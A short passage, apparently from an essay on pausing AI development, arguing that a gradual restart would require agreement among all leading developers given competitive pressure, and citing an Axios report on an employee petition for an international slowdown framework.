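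A gradual restart would work only if all the leading developers accepted it. Axios reports that over a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, because competition makes it too hard for any one company to slow down alone. Competitive pressure would be stronger at the end of a long halt, when the first company to break the agreement could gain two years on its rivals with a single training run.
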